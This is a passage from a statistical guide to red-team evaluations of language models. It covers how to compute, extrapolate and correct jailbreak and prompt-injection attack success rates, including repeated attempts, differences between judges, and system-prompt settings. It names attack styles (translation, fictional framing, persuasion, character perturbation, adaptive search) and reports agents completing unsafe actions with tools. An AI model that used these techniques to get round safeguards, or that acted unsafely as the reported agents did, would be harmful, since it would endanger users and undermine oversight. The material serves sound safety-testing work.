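| Sonnet 5 | No system prompt | 96.65% | 0.59% | 4.35 | 0.34 |
| Sonnet 5 | claude.ai | 99.20% | 1.54% | 4.57 | −0.12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | No system prompt | 97.71% | 0.40% | 4.65 | 0.33 |
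| Sonnet 4.6 | claude.ai | 98.29% | 0.99% | 4.45 | 0.11 |

Opus 4.8 distinguishes harmful from benign requests better than Sonnet 5 in both settings. Sonnet 5 has the lower ASR on claude.ai because it becomes much more cautious there, refusing almost three times as many benign requests as Opus 4.8. Whether Sonnet 5 is the better product depends on how much a wrongly refused request matters compared with a harmful answer.

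Greater caution alone doesn't explain the reversal between the two Sonnet models, because Sonnet 4.6 has the higher *d′* without a system prompt and Sonnet 5 has the higher *d′* on claude.ai. Distinguishing greater caution from a change in *d′* requires the refusal rate for benign requests in the same setting, as well as the ASR.

### Testing the bare model or the product

The main argument for testing without a system prompt is that every model then gets the same instructions, so a company cannot improve its model's score by writing a better prompt. The result also matters to developers who build on the API, which gives them direct access to the model. Anthropic encourages them to add safeguards comparable to its own prompt if their users may include minors or bad actors, but they don't have to. Anyone running an open-weight model can remove the system prompt.

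A test without a system prompt supports claims about how models behave by default. It can't show how well they follow safety instructions, which is also a result of training, and it doesn't predict how they will rank in a product.

The argument for testing the product is that its users never use the model on its own. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time on claude.ai. The lower figure would greatly understate how often a claude.ai user is likely to get an appropriate response.

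But a product result applies only to one version of the prompt, and it doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt. If the company revised the prompt after studying failures on the same test, the score may also be better than it would be on new requests.

Claiming that one model is safer across system prompts requires a crossed sweep like the one for decoding settings, with each model tested under every system prompt. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) tests one small Gemma model under 100 system prompts modeled on realistic deployments, with 2,622 attack prompts for each, and treats every pairing of model and system prompt as a separate variant. Comparing two models at this scale would take twice as many responses.

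The system prompts in such a study are a sample, like the requests. To generalize to new system prompts, an analysis has to resample whole system prompts as well as requests. A study with only three system prompts gives little evidence about others, however many requests it uses.

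## What changes when an attacker gets many attempts instead of one?

An attacker can usually try again after a failed attempt, so even a small chance of success per attempt adds up. How quickly it adds up depends on how the successes are spread among the requests. Two models with the same single-attempt ASR can therefore have very different ASRs after 20 attempts.

### The formula for k attempts

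Let $p_i$ be the probability that a single attempt on request *i* succeeds under fixed settings. If attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p_i)^k$. The expected ASR@*k* is the average of this over the requests:

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in 90 attempts about 60% of the time, and at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

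A test with one attempt per request provides little information about persistent attackers. Nguyen and colleagues got no successes from Llama 2-7B with one attempt per request, but an ASR@100 of 50%. A 0.7% chance of success per attempt on every request would be enough to explain both results. At that rate, a single pass through their 50 requests would find no successes about 70% of the time.

### Estimating ASR@k from stored attempts

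Suppose a tester has stored *M* attempts on a request, and *c* of them succeeded. The obvious estimate of the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *c*/*M*)ᵏ. With one success in ten attempts and *k* = 5, this gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

This method underestimates the success rate on average because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as *p* rises. An observed rate that is too high by chance raises the estimate less than one that is too low by the same amount lowers it.

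The standard solution comes from code-generation testing. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested whether OpenAI's Codex model could write working programs. They took the pass@*k* measure from Kulal and colleagues (2019), who generated *k* programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them worked. Chen and colleagues found that this could vary a lot by chance, so they generated 200 programs per problem and used an unbiased estimator:

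$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{M-c}{k}}{\binom{M}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* stored attempts that contain no success. Each selection is a fair sample of *k* attempts, so averaging over all of them introduces no bias. With *M* = 10 stored attempts, *c* = 1 success and *k* = 5, there are 252 selections, and 126 of them leave out the one success. The estimate is therefore 1 − 126/252 = 0.50.

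The estimator needs at least *k* stored attempts per request. When *k* equals *M*, it gives 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so its average across requests is the share with at least one success.

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. One success in ten attempts on a single request is compatible with a success probability from 0.3% to 44.5%, so the true ASR@5 for that request could be as low as 1% or as high as 95%. Averaging over many requests makes the overall rate much more reliable.

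### Why the spread between requests matters

The table shows four hypothetical models that all have a single-attempt ASR of 5%. In the two middle rows, the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over values between 0 and 1. Its parameters, *a* and *b*, set its shape, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

| Success probabilities | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@20 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
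|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 5% | 19% | 44% | 71% | 90% |
| Beta(0.05, 0.95) | 5% | 11% | 17% | 23% | 31% |
| 5% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If success probabilities across requests follow a Beta(0.05, 0.95) distribution, about 79% of requests have a probability below 1% and about 4% have a probability above 50%. Most successful attempts therefore come from a few requests, and repeated successes on the same request don't raise ASR@*k*. For a given average success probability, ASR@*k* is highest when every request has the same probability.

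The spread also explains how temperature can affect the success rate over many attempts while hardly changing it for one. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 models, the ASR over 49 attempts rose with temperature even where the single-attempt rate stayed flat. Chen and colleagues saw the same thing when models wrote programs. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100.

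### The Beta formula and its tail

For a Beta distribution, the share of requests that survive *k* attempts without a success has an exact formula. It is the average of $(1-p)^k$ over the distribution:

$$1-\text{ASR@}k = \frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\,dp} = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}.$$

Each factor in the product is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. The factors rise toward 1 because each failure makes it more likely that the request is a hard one. For Beta(0.05, 0.95) and 20 attempts, the product is 0.95/1 × 1.95/2 × … × 19.95/20 = 0.834, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.834, which rounds to the 17% in the table.

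When *k* is large, the product is approximately

$$1-\text{ASR@}k \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is a power law, and it falls much more slowly than the exponential $(1-p)^k$ for a single request. With *a* = 0.5, halving the share of surviving requests takes four times as many attempts. With *a* = 0.05, it takes about a million times as many.

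Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. When ASR@*k* is close to 100%, the surviving share follows a power law if, and under mild conditions only if, the distribution of success probabilities follows a power law near zero. The number of extremely hard requests therefore determines the long-run curve. Schaeffer and colleagues used this to explain why attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than a power law predicted. The attackers had broken every request within their budget, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the curve.

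### Predicting many attempts from a few

Running 1,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. One common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out that this breaks the assumptions of ordinary regression, because the points on the curve come from the same attempts and have unequal variances. The curve may also not follow a power law when the number of attempts is small. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each request, and recommend spending more attempts on the hardest requests.

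Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested a similar method on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. They made *m* = 100 attempts per request, estimated *a*, and extended the curve from the observed rate:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}k} = 1-(1-\text{ASR@}m)\left(\frac{m}{k}\right)^{\hat a}.$$

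Across the 12 combinations, the new method's predicted ASR@1000 differed from the measured value by 1.66 percentage points on average and by about 6 points at most. Putting each request's observed rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12.04 points. In six of the combinations the measured rate was above 97%, so a prediction could be at most 3 points too high, but the simple formula's prediction was more than 12 points too low in two of them.

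The same experiments show that the ranking of two attacks can depend on *k*. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitalization succeeded less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but more often within 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the attack model on 75%.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. The study adds random disturbances to AdvBench requests and tests them on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For two Qwen models, Biroli tried 10,000 disturbed versions of each of 400 requests. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 within the first thousand and showed no sign of leveling off, whereas under a power law it would settle at a fixed value.

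Biroli's method assumes that the logarithm of the success probability roughly follows a bell curve, which implies fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. Both methods used at most 100 versions of each request to predict the results for up to 10,000. Biroli's typically misjudged the surviving share by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 for the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 for the larger one. Biroli's main judge was poor, since a human audit of one model agreed with only 14% of the successes it had flagged. However, Biroli's method also predicted better than the Beta method under a stricter judge.

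If Biroli is right, Beta predictions should tend to be too low when *k* is large. Feng and colleagues' predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, though usually by less than 3 points. A tenfold extrapolation with the Beta formula therefore seems reasonable, but a hundredfold one is much less certain. Biroli couldn't test large commercial models, so we don't know which curve fits them best.

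A finite test list also limits what researchers can learn about the tail. Once every request except the hardest has succeeded many times, the curve depends almost entirely on that last request and falls exponentially. Biroli argues that this explains earlier reports of attacks speeding up after many attempts. A larger list would have delayed the speedup.

### Attempts that succeed and scenarios that fail

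The share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success can give very different impressions of the same data, as Anthropic's prompt injection tests for Claude Opus 5 show.

In the coding test, the attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. With thinking on, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000, and the attacker breached 13 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the expected number would have been

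$$40 \times \left[1-(1-0.0056)^{200}\right] \approx 27.$$

Chance would almost never reduce 27 to 13, so some scenarios must be much more vulnerable than others. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, 1,000 attempts at each would breach practically all 40. A Beta distribution that matches both published figures (*a* ≈ 0.2, *b* ≈ 38) predicts about 20 breached scenarios, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only 40 scenarios.

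The computer-use test had almost the same success rate per attempt, 0.54%, but all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about nine would have been breached. Opus 5 looks equally vulnerable in coding and computer use when measured per attempt, but attackers breached 32.5% of the coding scenarios and 7% of the computer-use scenarios.

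The success rate per attempt and the number of breached scenarios can move in opposite directions. Anthropic also ran the coding test with probes, an added safeguard that checks the material an agent reads for hidden instructions. For Claude Mythos 5, the probes lowered the success rate per attempt from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

The rise from eight breached scenarios to 11 is probably noise. A scenario in which one attempt in 200 succeeds on average has a 63% chance of being breached in any one test of 200 attempts. If the same test were run twice, such a scenario would be breached in one run but not the other nearly half the time. The evidence for a real rise would be weak even if the 11 breached scenarios included all of the original eight. The results would then differ on three scenarios, all in the same direction, and chance produces a split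 that uneven 25% of the time. Any other overlap would make the evidence weaker still.

The lower attempt rate isn't reliable either, because it reflects a fall from about 36 successes to 33. The test is therefore not good evidence that the probes helped or harmed Mythos 5 in coding. The probes clearly helped Opus 4.8 with thinking turned off, cutting its attempt rate from 17.44% to 4.11% and the number of breached scenarios from 38 to 26.

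The attack tool had also practiced on these 40 scenarios, so the rates could be quite different in new ones. Anthropic calls the setup deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setting and they risk detection with each attempt.

### Rates at one attempt and at fifteen

The Opus 5 card also reports results on a prompt injection benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked against several models. The last column shows what the attack success rate after 15 attempts would be if every attempt had the same chance of success.

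| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The successes against Sol seem to be especially concentrated. Its attack success rate is about 15 times that of Opus 5 at *k* = 1 and 10 times at *k* = 15, so Opus 5 has the lower rate in both cases, but its relative advantage is smaller with more attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included some, so the comparison may not be like for like.

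The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in its *Technical Blog* that it tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five malicious tasks, such as running a harmful script. The average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, 25 attempts would have brought the rate to virtually 100%. Some attacks must therefore have had very little chance of working, even when repeated.

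### When the budgets differ

Comparing success rates from different numbers of attempts can make a weak attack look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison between one method given 392 attempts and another given only one. The second method had generated 500 altered versions of each request while searching for a good attack, but the researchers tested only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that testing 392 of those versions would have been fairer.

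They also tested simple repetition by sending Llama 2 7B the 160 unaltered requests from a large jailbreak comparison, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 88% on this model, also with about 50 attempts, while most of the others scored below 60%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the judges were different and many of the requests were fairly harmless. Still, a new attack should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

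Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B reversed when both were allowed the same number of responses. An attack that places the request in a fictional story succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one response each, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses. With up to five responses each, the story attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%.

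Both gaps are too large for the choice of 50 requests alone to explain. If we treat the samples as separate, the 95% intervals are about 13 to 51 points for the rewriting attack's original lead and 33 to 67 points for the story attack's later lead. The number of responses may not account for the whole reversal, because the rewriting attack also lost four of its five starting points. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment, so we don't know how much the results would vary from run to run.

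Attacks that use the same number of responses can still differ in total effort, because some use other models to write prompts or do long calculations before sending anything to the target. Reporting a curve of ASR against *k*, along with this extra computation, lets readers compare attacks at the level of effort they care about.

### Confidence intervals for ASR@k

For claims about new requests, the sample size is still the number of requests. Although the test included 8,000 attempts, it covered only 40 scenarios. 13 of them were breached, so the Wilson interval for the breach rate is 20% to 48%.

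When there are more than *k* attempts per request, the tester can calculate the unbiased estimate for each request and treat these estimates as the data. The usual methods for clustered and paired results then apply. For example, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) use a paired bootstrap over whole problems in tests of mathematical reasoning.

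Storing extra attempts makes each request's estimate more precise. For a request with a 5% success probability, the standard deviation of the ASR@20 estimate falls from 48 percentage points with 20 stored attempts to 20 points with 80. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends storing two to four times as many attempts as the largest *k*. Extra attempts don't make up for testing too few requests.

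*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) computes its intervals by resampling prompts and warns that they leave out judge errors, differences between training runs, and the randomness of the *k* responses behind a worst-of-*k* score. The last warning seems unnecessary when prompts are chosen independently, because the randomness of the responses already contributes to the variation in scores across prompts, which resampling captures.

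The published intervals for extrapolated rates understate the true uncertainty. Feng and colleagues calculate them from the uncertainty in *a*. When the formula starts from the observed rate, this method treats that rate as exact. It also assumes that the Beta curve has the right shape, which Biroli disputes.

### Stopping after the first success

Many attacks stop as soon as the judge marks a response as a success, which saves money and doesn't change ASR@*k* at the full budget. The tester can still calculate the rate for any smaller number of attempts by counting the requests that first succeeded within that number. However, the estimator based on *M* and *c* no longer applies, because it assumes that the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance.

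Stopping at the first success distorts attempt-level success rates. Suppose half of the requests have a 50% chance of success per attempt, the other half have a 1% chance, and the attacker retries each request until it succeeds. The average success probability across requests is 25.5%. But an easy request takes two attempts on average and a hard one takes 100, so dividing total successes by total attempts gives only about 2%.

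Averaging the success rates of individual requests overstates the per-attempt success rate when the attacker stops at the first success. If every attempt has a 5% chance of success, each request's rate is one divided by its number of attempts, and the average of these rates is about 16%. A paper that uses this stopping rule should therefore report the attempt on which each success occurred, as well as the maximum number of attempts, *k*. A false positive from the judge also ends the search, and the chance of at least one false positive grows with *k*.

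### What counts as another attempt

The formula for ASR@*k* fits repeated sampling best, where the attacker sends the same text each time and only the random choices in the model's response differ. The success probability stays fixed, and one failure doesn't affect the next attempt.

An attacker can also vary the wording. If each attempt uses a new wording drawn at random in the same way, and gets one response, the formula still works, with *p* as the average success probability over all possible wordings. Sampling several responses to one wording can give a different success rate from sampling one response to each of several wordings. In the extreme case where 10% of wordings always work and the rest never do, 20 responses to one random wording would succeed 10% of the time, while one response to each of 20 random wordings would succeed 88% of the time. Biroli therefore counts wordings and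 responses separately.

Adaptive search uses the result of each attempt to choose the next one, so the success probability changes as the attacker learns. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such attacks from their method, as does Biroli. A tester can't calculate the success rate after ten adaptive attempts from the rate after one. The tester has to run the whole search up to the stated budget, and repeat it from the start to see how much the result varies.

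An attacker who adapts to a model can succeed far more often. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate on tasks they had set aside for testing rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. Repeating the existing attack many times would not have measured this weakness.

Public competitions mix all of these kinds of attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants could see a model's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times. The overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission.

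Dziemian and colleagues calculate their published rates per attempt, and these range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants could borrow ideas that had worked elsewhere and move to different scenarios, so this steady growth doesn't mean that an individual attack kept the same chance of success. A few skilled people also accounted for a large share of the successes. The rates describe what this group achieved with the effort it chose to spend on each model, and can't be converted into an ASR@*k* for a single attacker.

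## Does the judge make the same errors in every setting?

Every attack success rate is calculated from a judge's labels, and all judges make mistakes. A comparison can still be valid if the mistakes are equally common on both sides. But testers often check a judge on ordinary English chat and then use it on translations, stories and agent logs, where its error rate may be different.

### How errors distort a rate

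The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of genuinely successful attacks that the judge labels as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly labels as successes. If the true success rate is α, a share α of responses are genuine successes and 1 − α are failures, so the expected ASR is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

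Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make their ASRs look different. In their example, attacks on both models truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%, so the judge undercounts successes on the first model and overcounts them on the second. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first model, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% for the second.

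If both error rates are the same for models A and B, the expected gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}_A]-\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}_B] = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B).$$

If the judge has the same error rates in both settings, the measured gap in attack success rate is smaller than the true gap but keeps its direction, as long as the judge's true positive rate (TPR) is higher than its false positive rate (FPR). With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a true gap of 20 points appears as 17. If the error rates differ between settings, they can create a gap, hide one or reverse it.

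False positives distort the measured attack success rate most when attacks rarely succeed. At a true rate of 1%, the measured rate with the same judge would be 5.85%, and about 85% of the counted successes would be false. If the judge's FPR were 3% on another model, that model would appear about 2 points safer even if its true rate were also 1%.

### Settings where the errors change

Fictional framing, a common form of attack, can affect the judge as well as the model under test. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. Human annotators gave the storytelling versions the same labels as the originals, but HarmBench's judge missed 36% of the harmful stories, compared with 12% of the harmful originals. On this set, the ASR based on its labels would fall from 55% to 39% with no change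 in the harm. Llama Guard 3, another judge, missed only one fewer harmful response in story form and wrongly flagged only three more harmless ones.

Some attacks add strings of meaningless characters to a request, which can produce nonsensical answers that a judge wrongly counts as compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that flagged responses containing only special markers, such as the end-of-text marker, until the researchers filtered them out.

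A judge's errors can also depend on the model under test. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A judge's consistency can vary too. Larsen found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge, gave conflicting labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B, but to 3.61% of such pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B.

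In agent tests, a model's actions may cause harm that barely shows in what it writes. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models tasks with real tools and measured unsafe behaviour in two ways. A script checked the final state of files, databases and websites, and GPT-4.1 judged the log of each run. The table shows four of the models. The last column is the share of tasks that the judge labelled safe although the script found a concrete harm.

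| Model | Unsafe, model judge | Unsafe, script | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 5.7% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 6.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks much safer than o3-mini under the model judge and much less safe under the script. Both could still be right, because the judge also counts unsafe attempts that failed, which the script can't detect. The last column is better evidence of error. If the scripts are correct, the judge missed completed harms about twice as often for the two newer models, which makes them look safer than they are. Many of the missed harms involved security or credentials.

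*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses automatic checks wherever an action or its result is enough to determine the label, and a model judge only when the action needs interpretation. The judge doesn't see a run's experimental condition, so that information can't influence its labels. Runs without a clear verdict are left out of the rate. The researchers track how many runs they could score in each condition, because uneven exclusions could themselves make the rates differ between conditions.

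### One set of attacks, three judges

The translation attack that scored so differently under two judges was one of eight that Nguyen and colleagues tried on their three small models and 50 AdvBench requests. They scored all eight with three judges:

- the keyword rule, which only looks for refusal phrases;
- a classifier trained on people's choices between pairs of responses;
- the judge model, Qwen3-30B, which uses the StrongREJECT rubric to score how specific and convincing an answer is.

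The table gives the ASR across all 150 combinations of request and model.

| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting guided by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fictional story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, but last under the rubric, where it does worse than sending the request unaltered. The researchers' own review found that 31 of Vicuna's 50 responses were only back-translations. The keyword rule counted all 50 as successes and the classifier counted 40, so the classifier must have wrongly accepted at least 21 of the 31 back-translations. The review doesn't show that the rubric judge scored the other 19 correctly.

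The results for the fictional story are harder to interpret. The classifier found no successes and the rubric judge found 56. The classifier may miss harm in narrative form, as the HarmBench judge did, or the rubric judge may count vivid stories with no useful content as successes. The two may also define success differently. Deciding between these explanations would require independent human labels for the individual responses, which Nguyen and colleagues don't have.

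Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive versions of the requests and judged the answers, so the high rate for persuasion under the rubric may partly reflect the judge's reaction to its own style.

### False positives add up

A judge that is accurate on single responses can be very inaccurate over many attempts. If it wrongly marks a share *f* of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *k* failed attempts is $1-(1-f)^k$.

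| FPR per response | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 99% |

With an FPR of 1%, a model that never complies would therefore have an expected ASR@100 of 63%. When some attempts do succeed, with probability $p_i$ on request *i*, the expected rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR@}k] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left[1-\big(1-\text{TPR}\,p_i-\text{FPR}\,(1-p_i)\big)^k\right].$$

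False positives add up more slowly if they are concentrated on a few requests, just as real successes do.

This matters for the ASR@100 of 50% that Nguyen and colleagues found with the rubric judge for Llama 2-7B without an attack. On the same test, the classifier gave 80% and the keyword rule gave 100%. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. An FPR of 0.7% could explain the rubric judge's 50% even if no attempt really succeeded.

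That probably isn't what happened. An informal manual review put the rate at about 42% and largely agreed with the rubric judge on the cases it had flagged. But the review relied on one author's subjective judgment, and the paper doesn't fully specify which responses each judge scored.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides much more human evidence, with 6,642 human labels covering five attacks on four open-weight models. All the labels are for responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful, but its distribution of scores fits the counts. In one comparison, an attack that can try up to 10,000 altered versions of each request had the highest ASR before correcting for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

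The correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. This lowers the ASR too much when a request has several flagged responses, because the attack succeeds if even one of them is harmful. At a precision of 22%, the chance that at least one of five flagged responses is harmful would be 71% if they were independent. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

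The title refers to four other judges, whose accuracy was close to 50% on a balanced subset of these labels. The sample excludes all responses that the first judge considered safe, including the obvious refusals, so these four judges may still perform better than chance in ordinary use.

Adding more judges may not help much, because the four judges shared many of their errors. On some requests, they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. One judge's accuracy was 54% overall but 17% on responses that all the others had mislabeled.

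### Correcting the rate

If the TPR and FPR are known, a tester can solve the error formula for the true rate:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. It recovers the true rate of 50% for both models in the example by Chouldechova and colleagues. For ASR@*k*, the error rates must describe the judge's verdict on a whole request after *k* attempts, because errors on single responses add up across attempts.

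In practice, testers have to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the interval. With *n* judged responses, $m_1$ labeled successes and $m_0$ labeled failures, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\alpha) = \frac{\dfrac{\text{ASR}(1-\text{ASR})}{n}+(1-\hat\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+\hat\alpha^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

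Suppose a judge reports an ASR of 20% on 400 requests, and its TPR and FPR are estimated at 90% and 5% from 100 labeled successes and 100 labeled failures. The corrected ASR is 17.6%, and the margin of error grows from 3.9 to 6.3 points. Uncertainty about the FPR adds far more to the variance than uncertainty about the TPR, because most of the attacks failed. When the ASR is low, labeling more failed attacks therefore reduces the margin of error more than labeling more successful ones.

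A published error rate may use a different denominator from the one the correction requires. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which studies how tense and language affect refusals, checked its judge on 270 responses and reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. These figures are 10 and 26 errors divided by all 270 responses. The correction requires dividing false positives by the number of safe responses and false negatives by the number of unsafe ones, which gives about 13% for both.

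This affects the study's conclusion that its ASRs are lower bounds. With false-positive and false-negative rates both near 13%, the judge understates the ASR when the true rate is above about 50% and overstates it below that. An overall agreement figure, such as the 86% that *Before Retrieval Begins* reports for its judge, cannot be used in the formula because it combines the two kinds of error.

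### How many human labels it takes

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the classic correction with prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI starts from the judge's rate on all responses and subtracts the judge's average error on a random, human-labeled sample. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. In tests on people's preferences between chatbot answers, with about 40 to 50 labels per comparison, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the classic correction and 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI.

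The next table shows roughly how many randomly chosen responses people must label for a margin of 5 points. It applies the variance formulas for both methods to one attempt per request, and assumes the sample of judged responses is large enough to add almost no uncertainty.

| Judge's TPR and FPR | Classic, true rate 10% | Tuned PPI, true rate 10% | Classic, true rate 50% | Tuned PPI, true rate 50% |
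|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 5% | 110 | 60 | 150 | 110 |
| 90% and 10% | 220 | 80 | 220 | 140 |
| 80% and 20% | 680 | 120 | 680 | 250 |
| Human labels only | 140 | 140 | 380 | 380 |

When the judge is weak, the classic correction needs more labels than estimating the rate from labels alone. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, even with a false positive rate of 30%. But the observed rate in that example is also 30%, so the corrected estimate is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same judge and a true rate of 50%, a margin of ±5 points would take about 640 labels.

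These numbers apply to each setting separately. If two settings each have a margin of 5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 7 points. Reducing that to 5 points takes twice as many labels in each setting.

Labels from chat cannot replace labels from the new setting. Suppose the true rate is 10% in both chat and translation, but the judge's FPR is 5% in chat and 30% in translation, with a TPR of 90% in both. The observed ASRs are 13.5% and 36%. Correcting both with the chat error rates gives 10% and 36.5%, which widens the false gap from 22.5 to 26.5 points. The classic correction, unlike ordinary PPI, remains valid when the true rate changes between the labeled sample and the test, but both fail if the judge's error rates change. When a tester labels a fresh random sample in each setting, tuned PPI is better because it is more precise.

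Splitting the labels too finely also causes problems. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) checks its judge against expert labels in 11 categories of computer-use tasks, for two agents. This is more detail than most studies provide, but 250 tasks leave only about 23 per category. If half the runs in a category were safe and the judge flagged none of those safe runs, its true FPR there could still be as high as 28%.

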